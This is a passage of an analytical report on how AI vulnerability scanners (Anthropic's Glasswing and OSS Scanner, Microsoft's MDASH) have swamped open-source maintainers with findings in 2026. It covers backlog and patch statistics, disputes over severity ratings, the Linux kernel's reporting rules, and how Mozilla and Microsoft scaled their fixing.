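| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 830 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 790 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 260 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 390 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 100 |

By early October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of its over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its reviewers had worked through a little under 1,000 a month since late May. At 1,000 a month, the remaining 23,000 or so would have taken almost two more years if the models found nothing new in the meantime.

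The models found more than 8,000 new candidates over the next month, and the outside firms reviewed only a few hundred. One month is a short period, and the firms may deliver their results in batches. But at 1,000 a month, reviewing the 31,590 candidates that remained on 2 November would take more than two and a half years. These are rough estimates based on Anthropic's totals, not Anthropic's own estimates. In June, Garrity had estimated about 2.4 years from the pace at which Anthropic was sending reports.

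Reporting and patching are both slower than review in the table. The firms confirmed about 790 findings a month, but maintainers received only about 260 reviewed reports a month and released about 100 patches. The gap between total confirmed findings and total reviewed reports grew from about 1,260 in May to about 4,150 in November. Some of the findings in that gap will never be reported because they duplicate known bugs or because the maintainers would not fix them. Anthropic attributes the delay for many others to a lack of capacity. Ten times as many reviewers would let Anthropic clear its own backlog but would leave maintainers with a much larger one.

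Maintainers have continued to produce roughly 100 patches a month, even though Anthropic more than tripled the total number of reports it had sent. The number of known patches was 97 in May, 421 around the start of September and 629 in November. Companies that scan their own code, such as Mozilla with Firefox, have fixed flaws much faster.

### What VulnCheck and Schneier objected to

Patrick Garrity follows the program for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. His articles on it became harsher over the year. In June he called Anthropic's openness a meaningful first step, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, says the number of fixes looks like a staggering failure.

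Garrity works mainly from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Until the disclosure window closes, an entry shows little more than a status, some severity ratings and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the full text of the finding. Once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed, but this doesn't show whether the finding was any good.

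On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks them down into 4,866 reported to maintainers, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment.

The totals for fixed flaws differ between the dashboard and the ledger. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 fixed ones in the ledger. By November, the totals were 629 on the dashboard and 217 in the ledger. Garrity also found 70 CVEs in one of Anthropic's lists and 82 in another, and wondered whether AI had helped compile the ledger without enough review.

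KIberblick compared the November figures and found that VulnCheck had copied them correctly but chosen the less favorable one. The dashboard total of 629 counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Only 217 of those flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck's most striking claim, that two months brought 12,000 new findings and just 15 fixes, depends on that status. The dashboard shows 208 fixes for the same two months, which is still very few next to 12,000 findings. Garrity is also right that outsiders cannot reproduce Anthropic's total by adding up the ledger, even though the ledger exists so that they can check.

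Garrity's argument about the duplicates is weaker. The number in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and he took this as proof of his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But in the ledger, "duplicate" means a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. A finding that repeats an issue somebody else already knew about counts as withdrawn. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic was bad at recognizing its own repeats. Garrity's September article gives better evidence for his warning, listing 18 published findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

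VulnCheck also questions how the true positive rate, the share of checked findings that turn out to be real, could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. This is possible because Anthropic calculates the rate only from the 6,376 findings that the outside firms have reviewed, about 17% of all candidates, and counts duplicates as real. The firms check only whether a bug exists and leave the maintainers to decide whether it matters, so the rate also counts bugs that are unlikely to be fixed, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the true positive count only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches are slow to arrive.

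VulnCheck has tracked 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026 by early November, and knows of attacks using only two of them. Garrity concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but the number of attacks is poor evidence for that, since private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before anyone attacks.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, had earlier welcomed the findings but called it weird that almost none had been patched (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). He thought there was "something fishy about the data", without saying what, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

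Anthropic defends its secrecy on the usual grounds for coordinated disclosure. That defense was good in June, when few of the disclosure windows had closed, but it is less complete now. By November, maintainers and others had issued 733 public identifiers for the program's findings, including CVEs and GitHub's own advisories, and anyone can look up the published ones. Secrecy also does not explain why Anthropic's own totals disagree, since correcting a total would not reveal a security flaw.

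### Why the severity ratings differ

Garrity's September article includes a widely repeated comparison of severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

As of May, Claude had rated 27% of all its candidate findings high or critical. The share is about nine in ten in Garrity's sample because Anthropic sends the highest-rated findings to reviewers first, and those are the ones that reach maintainers. KIberblick advises readers to distrust any scanner with such a high share, which comes close to assuming that the sample reflects all of Claude's findings.

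Even so, maintainers downgraded about 44% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical, assuming they raised no ratings. In May, the outside firms had downgraded 31% of the real flaws that Claude had put in those categories. Maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so the comparison mostly leaves out findings they dismissed as ordinary bugs. Including those would probably widen the gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers'.

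Part of the gap would appear even if the model overrated findings as often as it underrated them. When reviewers take the highest-rated findings first, they see most of the overrated ones, while the underrated ones remain unreviewed. The size of this effect is unknown because few of the lower-rated findings have been reviewed. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by May, and the model had rated about 1,750 of the findings checked by then as high or critical. That leaves around 150 reviews for the nearly 17,000 candidates with lower ratings.

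Garrity suspects that the model applies a generic idea of severity and would do better with instructions from an expert. He also complains that the ledger omits the scores behind each rating, so outsiders cannot see where Claude and the maintainers disagree. Anthropic concedes that its reports can overstate severity or misunderstand what a project assumes about its users. According to its disclosure policy, it generally accepts the maintainers' rating in a dispute.

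An inflated rating wastes a small team's time because urgent reports go to the front of the queue. Maintainers put off other work to read a "critical" report that turns out to describe a minor bug. A rating that is too low doesn't disrupt their work at the time, but the flaw stays open.

### OSS Scanner

Anthropic responded to its own backlog by letting projects skip the queue. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, the free service that curl joined at the end of that month. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as an optional fast track that sends participating projects reports straight from the company's strongest models, with no human review. The idea comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs by feeding them unexpected input.

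A project's core maintainers apply on GitHub. Anthropic accepts established projects that matter for infrastructure or users' security, and normally turns down brand-new projects and copies of existing ones. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, an accepted project receives an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email. Each report explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a fix if the models have produced one. Later scans look for newly introduced flaws and ones that earlier scans missed.

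Maintainers can tell the scanner which parts to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they would find useful. This guidance addresses one cause of the inflated ratings for projects that take the time to write it. A disclosure deadline applies only if an Anthropic reviewer later validates the finding. Maintainers can also pause the reports or go back to receiving only reviewed ones.

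Before the launch, penetration testers, specialists in breaking into systems with permission, assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. The findings came from 48 projects.

| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but a duplicate of a known issue or another finding | 11 | 11% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1% |

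This is a very good result, much better than the 9% of false findings in May, though a single error in a sample of this size is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The larger limitation is that the testers judged the findings against Anthropic's criteria, and maintainers had no part in the verdict. curl's maintainers accepted a far smaller share of their own batch a month later, but the scanner had rated none of those findings high or critical, and the test before the launch left out such lower-rated findings. A project that signs up gets those too, and a mature project that has already fixed its worst flaws may get little else. Stenberg also notes that the same email to curl contained another 23 findings that the scanner classified as ordinary bugs, and that the team had not yet looked at them two weeks later.

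Some maintainers are happy with the unfiltered reports. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including the unfiltered ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said a report with a working exploit attached was "basically job done" for an engineer.

### Who does the checking now

VulnCheck objects that OSS Scanner shifts the work of validation to maintainers. This is true, and Anthropic does not deny it, but careful maintainers already reproduced reported flaws themselves, even when a security firm had done so first. People therefore often checked a good report twice. Removing the first check saves time overall if almost all the reports are good. The firms rejected only 6 to 9% of the findings they reviewed, so their checks screened out few reports.

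The firms also corrected the severity of almost a third of the serious findings, looked for existing fixes and wrote the reports, which is work that maintainers would find harder to go without. Stenberg's complaint that OSS Scanner's reports are far too long suggests how useful the firms' report writing was.

Duplicates are the clearest example of the work that unchecked reports create for maintainers. Poireault reports that by 8 October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. On 2 November Anthropic counted only 3,225 direct reports, although it had kept sending them. It explains that it had stopped counting the many findings that duplicated its others, along with some it had withdrawn. Maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports that were duplicates or were later withdrawn. Someone who reads one project's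 reports in sequence would probably notice most of the duplicates, and under the fast track that person is a maintainer.

The slow review had also unintentionally protected maintainers. The six firms that had to approve each report could send out no more than a few hundred a month across all projects. OSS Scanner has no such limit, and a project can receive 45 findings in one email. Maintainers now have to manage the load themselves by choosing to join, pause or leave. They know their own workload, which Anthropic can only guess at, but they have to decide before they know how many reports will come.

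The scanner gains no authority to change code, and maintainers decide whether to use the patches it suggests. Anthropic has stopped deciding whether each finding deserves a maintainer's time. For projects on the fast track, people who know the code now see everything the scanner reports. In the ordinary queue, the model arguably has more influence, because its severity rating largely determines which candidates a person sees. If it wrongly rates a dangerous flaw as low, the flaw can go unread for years without anyone's approval.

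Anthropic has also put some money into the later steps. It works with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage reports. In August it committed $35 million in credits to a fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026), a technology news site. The grants will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Under a scanning offer Anthropic announced at the same time, a person must review and approve every patch before anyone applies it.

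OSS Scanner is least useful to projects with the fewest maintainers. Anthropic recommends it to teams that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws and have time to look into more. A volunteer who cannot keep up is better off in the ordinary queue, where a reviewer checks each finding before the project receives it. But their project may have serious flaws among the 31,590 candidates that no reviewer has opened, or among the thousands that reviewers have confirmed but Anthropic has not yet reported.

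## The GitHub and Microsoft pilot: tested fixes instead of bug reports

With OSS Scanner, Anthropic let maintainers choose to receive reports that no person had checked. In a 2026 pilot, staff at GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, instead checked each finding and worked out a fix before a maintainer saw it. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

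### Two days per project

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced the scanner, codenamed MDASH, in May as a tool for the company's security engineers and a few outside customers. The engineers also use it on Windows. Several of MDASH's developers came from the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and patch flaws by themselves.

A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the pilot's steps. A Microsoft model called MAI Cyber scans the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removes duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then check by hand that each remaining problem is real and work out a specific fix. The maintainer gets a private report only after this work is done. The manual checking averaged about two days per project.

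The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

Two days per project could mean two days of work by one person or by all seven researchers. The first reading gives about 96 hours for the six projects, or roughly an hour per report. The second gives 672 hours, or almost seven hours per report.

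An ImageMagick maintainer told the organizers that understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix can start. For 99 reports, that is about 50 to 99 hours. Even if the pilot's reports had needed no reading, maintainers would have saved at most about as many hours of reading as the researchers spent on checking, and possibly far fewer. The pilot's advantage is that salaried researchers spent those hours instead of the few people who can approve a change. Maintainers may also have saved time on designing fixes, which is probably a larger benefit. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depends entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

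### What a comparison group would add

Of the pilot's 99 reports, 14 (14%) had a released fix, compared with 629 released patches for about 5,100 reports (12%) at Anthropic. The pilot's higher figure of 55 fixes includes unreleased ones, which Anthropic's total leaves out. The two programs covered different projects over different periods, so the similar percentages don't show that they worked equally well.

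The six projects were also unusual because all of them came from the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which pays maintainers to improve their security and teaches them how. Caddy and Express were in an earlier group of 71 projects, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025). One project in that group turned on automatic code scanning, wrote a procedure for handling vulnerability reports and began testing its code with random input. Maintainers with such preparation would probably have handled ordinary reports better than most.

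The pilot changed several things at once, and any of them could explain the result. Maintainers received only about 16 reports per project, they already knew the sender, an expert had confirmed each flaw, and each report included a suggested fix. To measure how much the fixes contributed, GitHub could report confirmed flaws in the same projects, include a fix with a random half of them, and compare the maintainers' hours and the time until release.

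### The same scanner on the Linux kernel

FORGE Lab also used MDASH on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) says the 59 reports led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs. For eight flaws, the researchers built working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

About 64% of the reports had led to a merged fix by 11 November. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the six-project pilot, because nobody chose the kernel for being well prepared, and its maintainers were already overloaded. Still, 59 reports from a specialist laboratory are little evidence of how the kernel's maintainers would cope with thousands.

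### The kernel's rules for AI-found bugs

The Linux kernel project now asks everyone who uses AI to find bugs to do much of what FORGE Lab did. Longtime developer Willy Tarreau wrote the project's rules for reporting these bugs, which came with Linux 7.1 in May, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires reporters to treat bugs found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug, often on the same day. Reporters should still withhold the reproducer and give it to maintainers privately if asked. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that a rewrite of the rules has since confirmed that these bugs should be reported publicly, with no period of secrecy.

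The rest of the document is mostly about saving the reader's time. A report should be short, in plain text, and limited to consequences the reporter can verify. The reporter should test both the reproducer and a proposed fix before sending the report, and must be available afterwards to answer questions and run more tests. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these requirements. Most of what reached the security team were ordinary bugs, which suggests that reporters had as much trouble telling security bugs from ordinary ones at the kernel as at curl.

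*AI Coding Assistants*, a separate document in the Linux kernel documentation, gives instructions to the AI tools themselves. For any bug that isn't trivial, the tool must try to build a reproducer, and stop if the bug no longer looks real. Writing a fix is then "not optional", because a tool that can find a bug can nearly always repair it. The tool must test the fix, discard it if it fails, and state what it could not test. It must never send anything itself.

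### Who answers for a patch

Every patch to the kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the submitter certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. AI tools may not add this line. The person who adds it must review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it.

The policy goes back to a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025, according to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026). The maintainers agreed that human accountability was not negotiable and that contributors should disclose their use of AI, and the project introduced an "Assisted-by" tag for this. The accountability rule remained, but *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by October the project had dropped the tag requirement and was using AI from Meta to help review code.

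The rules are much stricter in drivers/staging, the directory for drivers that are not yet good enough for the main kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains it, leaves easy tasks there so that beginners can learn to prepare a patch and respond to reviewers. In August he announced that he would reject patches written by language models, except for confirmed fixes of real vulnerabilities, according to *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026), an article on a Russian Linux site. AI tools could clean up the directory quickly, but the beginners would learn nothing, and the kernel will need some of them as reviewers later.

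Other projects have reached a similar position on responsibility. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the published AI rules of 67 open-source projects and communities as of February 2026:

| Main approach | Projects | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Allow AI under conditions | 40 | A person must understand, explain and answer for the contribution |
| Prohibit | 14 | No AI-written code, mostly because its copyright status is unclear |
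| Apply the ordinary quality rules | 13 | The same standard whether or not AI helped |

Even among the 40 that allow AI, 43% exclude some uses of it, such as fully generated patches or unverified security reports. Half ask for evidence, which can be as simple as a pasted test log. curl is in the group that applies its ordinary rules. These shares don't describe open source as a whole, because the researchers found explicit AI rules in only 37 of the 800 most popular GitHub repositories and reached the other 30 projects by following links from those.

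### Patches need reviewers too

Requiring a fix moves work to the sender only if the fix is good. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of a study that found that half of AI-written patches for vulnerabilities don't work. A plausible patch that fails may take a maintainer more work than a bare report, since somebody has to discover that it fails.

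Tim Saucer works on Apache DataFusion, a program for querying large data sets, where reviewers' time has been the bottleneck for as long as he has been involved. In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026) describes a day when three people sent AI-written solutions to the same problem, and he had to work out whether any of them had checked the result. He points out that he could have given the problem to an AI agent himself. If that is right, an untested patch is worth almost nothing to a maintainer with the same tools, and the sender's real contribution is checking that the patch works.

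The kernel's experience has been mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the kernel, BPF, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, which is what the rules were meant to achieve. But Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer of the memory-management code stepped down over the time lost to bad AI patches, which reduced review capacity in one of the kernel's most delicate areas. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that in November, Torvalds thought the worst of the flood of AI-prompted patches might be over.

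The patches may be improving. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the changes people propose to SwiftTerm, his library for building command-line windows. He says that over the past year AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right.

### Evidence from 120,918 bug reports

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Hong Kong, looks more broadly at which kinds of AI help go with good reports. It covers 120,918 bug reports that 101 projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. The researchers drew 100 of the projects at random from 376 popular, active ones on GitHub and added the Linux kernel. For each report, they recorded whether AI had found the bug or only helped a person report it, what the AI had done, and whether the maintainers accepted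 the bug as real.

Nobody could read that many reports, so a language model, GLM 5.3, labeled them. A DeepSeek model then labeled them all again. Three people settled the cases where the models disagreed, so they would not have caught mistakes that both models made.

Hidden AI use is probably a bigger problem. The study counts AI as involved only if the discussion shows it or a maintainer suspects it, which gives 3,000 reports, or 2.5%. The share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but Stenberg saw signs of AI in nearly every report to curl this year. Many reports in the study's comparison group may therefore have had AI help, which would blur the differences between the groups.

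The researchers compared reports that had a clear verdict, adjusting for differences between projects and over time, and expressed the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2.25 means that a report with even odds of being valid would have odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance, with that kind of AI help.

| What AI helped with | Odds ratio for a valid report | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing and testing the bug | 2.25 | 1.16–4.38 |
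| Diagnosing the cause | 1.42 | 1.07–1.87 |
| Recommending a fix | 1.36 | 1.02–1.82 |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78–1.41 |

Help with writing made no detectable difference. The result for fixes narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. These results don't prove that AI help made the reports better. People who reproduce a bug may be more careful in general, and the wide interval for reproduction is consistent with a small effect.

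Maintainers nevertheless rejected eight of only 34 openly AI-made reproducers (23.5%), against 5.1% of the others. They also used a larger share of the AI-made ones, though that difference could be chance. The two findings about reproduction are compatible if a reproducer's usefulness depends on whether someone ran it before sending it. Liu and colleagues suggest that many AI-made reproducers failed because the reporter had given the AI too little information about how the program was running.

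Fixes fared worse than reproducers. Maintainers rejected or corrected about half of all proposed fixes, whether or not AI wrote them, and rejected a third even of the fixes for real bugs. A pilot that supplies fixes has to do much better than this to save maintainers time, and a team of seven specialists can probably do so.

The 396 reports in which AI found the bug are the most like a scanner's output. Maintainers replied to fewer than a fifth of them within 30 days, and 62% never got a clear verdict. Of the 160 closed within 90 days, 71 had no comments. Maintainers seem to protect their time by leaving such reports unread, so some real bugs will stay unfixed.

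The researchers then sent maintainers 53 reports of bugs they had found with AI. Before sending each report, they reran the reproducer on the latest version, a colleague checked the test for mistakes, and a named person agreed to answer questions. Maintainers accepted 37 reports (70%) and rejected two, with no clear verdict on the rest. In the main data, 26% of AI-found bugs were accepted. Like the pilot, this trial had no comparison group. Its bugs also came from automated testing with unexpected input, a method whose reports tend to be valid anyway.

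### Maintainers' own use of AI

Maintainers also use AI for checking, mostly to investigate code and recommend fixes. The share of their replies that openly involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 0.31% in 2025 and 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026. It reached 6.9% in August. Automated bots wrote about two thirds of these replies, and five projects accounted for 64% of the 2026 total, so most projects have barely started using AI this way.

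The numbers of bug reports and replies in these projects grew little over the period. Security teams, however, have seen larger increases. OpenSSL's security inbox, for example, went from about nine messages a month to about 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). The difference is probably because most of the increase goes to private security channels, which the study did not cover. The study also left out the busiest projects.

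### Money and staff

Industry groups responded with five initiatives between May and July 2026, by Poireault's count. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, backed by $5 billion. The security company Chainguard started Athena, the Linux Foundation started Akrites, a financial-industry forum within the foundation set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, and the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance. The US government added Gold Eagle, a planned clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

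It is too early to say how many reviewers these efforts have added. A Red Hat engineer says Lightwell is meant to protect the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use, so it may not help volunteer projects that those customers don't use. There is demand for repair work. Chainguard's security chief says banks have used frontier models to find flaws that they are not equipped to fix.

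Existing funding is spread very unevenly. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed, a full-time engineer costs about $150,000 a year, so Apache's entire income would pay for 16 engineers for all its projects, including DataFusion.

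Smaller programs have paid for training and preparation. The GitHub fund helped its projects write reporting procedures and set up automatic tests. Alpha-Omega, which gives grants to open-source projects, also publishes advice for maintainers who have never handled a vulnerability report. Its *Handling Your First GHSA* notes that the people who triage reports, write fixes and ship releases are mostly unpaid volunteers. This help can shorten the time each report takes, but it gives volunteers little extra time to handle them.

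### Can the sender's checking keep up?

The pilot's figures allow a rough estimate of what expert checking would cost on a large scale. Alpha-Omega expects about 100,000 CVEs in 2026. If each report takes one to seven hours to check, as in the pilot, checking that many would take 100,000 to 700,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 to 340 people. At $150,000 per person, that would cost between $7 million and $50 million a year. The estimate leaves out GitHub's work on duplicates and assumes that other software is no harder to check, but even several times that sum would be small compared with Lightwell's budget.

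Finding enough people to check reports is harder than funding them. The number of CVEs published by late October was 125% higher than a year before. To keep up with that growth, a checking team would have to more than double in size every year or cut its time per report by more than half. Anthropic fell behind even with help from six outside security firms.

Software can do part of the checking, and it probably did in the pilot. If there were at least 2,000 raw findings, the researchers' 96 to 672 hours would have allowed at most about 3 to 20 minutes for each, which is too little to investigate a flaw and design a fix. In that case, either software discarded many of the findings before the researchers saw them, or the researchers dismissed most at a glance. Filtering by software lets experts keep up with the findings for longer, but it risks discarding real flaws. Checking a sample of the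 discarded findings by hand would show how large that risk is.

The kernel's rules spread the checking over everyone who runs a scanner. In principle, the capacity for checking then grows with the number of reporters, while a central team like FORGE Lab's grows only as fast as Microsoft can hire. But many people who send AI-written changes to DataFusion are students or have almost no history on GitHub. They can run a reproducer, but often only a program's maintainers know enough to judge whether a fix is right for it.

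## Firefox and Windows: companies that review their own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Microsoft, which makes Windows, employ people who know the code well enough to judge a fix. Each company finds flaws in its own product, checks them, fixes them and releases the update, so it can move staff to whichever step falls behind. Both fixed several times as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025.

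### 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company's first attempts to review Firefox's code with language models produced too many false alarms to be practical. The method became practical once models could test whether a suspected bug was real. In early 2026, Mozilla's engineers built a harness, software that gives a model tools and instructions, on top of their existing systems for fuzzing, or automated testing with unexpected input. The harness assigns a model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and instructs it to find the bug and build a test case that triggers it. Engineers watched the first runs live and adjusted the instructions, then ran many searches in parallel.

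Requiring a test case handles much of the first step of triage, because it filters out suspected bugs that nobody can reproduce before they reach an engineer. Mozilla also had to connect the harness to its existing process for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and shipping fixes. This took many rounds of changes, made with the engineers who received the findings.

Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Most of the 180 were not enough on their own to take over a browser, because Firefox confines each site's code to a sandbox and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla rates a flaw high if ordinary browsing can trigger it and the failure is of a dangerous type, such as a use-after-free. It generally doesn't build an attack to see whether the flaw is exploitable. As a result,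 Mozilla fixes some flaws that no attacker could have used, but its engineers skip most of the debate over severity that curl's maintainers go through.

The companies also had less paperwork than curl, which publishes an advisory for each vulnerability. Firefox 150 fixed 316 bugs that Mozilla had found itself, with Mythos or by other means, and three CVEs covered them all.

In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders had reported only 41 of them. For the other 382, Mozilla did not have to question an outside reporter, agree on a publication date or explain a rejection.

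More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. People wrote and reviewed the patches, and others triaged findings, tested fixes and managed the releases. If each fix took seven hours, as at curl in May, April's fixes would take about 2,960 hours. curl's seven maintainers, who together work 68 hours a week, would need ten months. A hundred engineers could do it in under a week, though Mozilla says its staff worked long days for months. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, warned other teams that they might have to "reprioritize everything else", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

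### What followed at Mozilla

Mozilla shipped more of the Mythos fixes in the small updates around version 150, and OpenAI later reported another 81 flaws with suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security fixes in Firefox 159, released in late October. Its headline credits all of them to OpenAI's tools, which is doubtful because OpenAI counted only 81. Firefox 160 followed on 10 November with almost 100 more.

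Recent CVE counts for Firefox look worse than April's partly because Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw it finds itself, instead of grouping them, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They add that CVE counts are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

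By November the Firefox team was putting 27% of its engineering effort into fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Versions 159 and 160 came out about two weeks apart and together contained some 260 fixes, roughly ten times a typical month's total in 2025. If these figures are comparable, Mozilla made about ten times as many fixes with less than three times the effort, so the time per fix fell to about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the effort figure is second-hand and many of the new flaws may have been easier to fix than those of 2025.

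To achieve this gain, the team still had to move about a sixth of its effort from other work to security, which a team without other paid work to postpone cannot do. Mozilla may recover some of that time through design changes that rule out whole classes of flaw. For example, its engineers had earlier frozen certain internal objects that attackers had used to escape the sandbox. The harness's logs showed that the models tried that route many times and failed, so those attempts left nothing to review or patch.

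### Windows: AI drafts, people approve

Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes how MDASH, the scanner from the company's pilot with outside projects, filters its Windows findings in two stages. First, MDASH scans critical parts of Windows, and models from several families debate whether each candidate flaw is real. A second system, built for Windows, then tries to prove the flaw. Engineers receive only the highest-confidence findings.

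Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) gives some idea of how many real flaws MDASH loses on the way, using a test set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, of which it missed 52:

| Where MDASH lost the flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| The scan did not find it | 8 |
| The debate wrongly rejected it | 10 |
| The system could not produce a working demonstration | 34 |

In one of the rejected cases, the scan had correctly found a use-after-free but described it as a risk "if" some other code released the memory. The models in the next stage rejected the finding for lack of proof that this could happen. A newer model identified the exact line that released the memory. With newer models, the system solved up to 23 of the 52 cases.

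A loss of 3.5% is small, but the test set indicates roughly what kind of flaw to look for, and nobody knows how many flaws Windows has. Microsoft says that proving a flaw is also the main bottleneck on real code. At this step, machine skill, rather than the number of reviewers, limits how many findings get through.

A finding that survives goes into the tools that engineers already use to review code, where it gets an owner and eventually a proposed change. AI helps the owner understand the failure, drafts a fix in the style of the surrounding code and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. It also picks the regression tests most likely to be affected. These tests check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Microsoft is building tools to generate and validate fixes from start to finish, but people still review the code, evaluate the findings, decide which risks to accept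 and judge whether a fix is good enough to ship.

Until May 2026, Microsoft fixed between 58 and 167 flaws a month, much as it had in 2025. Windows Central's *Windows 11’s massive July 2026 update fixes 570 vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 200 fixes in June and 570 in July. The monthly total reached nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft had fixed 1,261 flaws in all of 2020, its previous record year. The November release fixed another 1,093, bringing the year's total above 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

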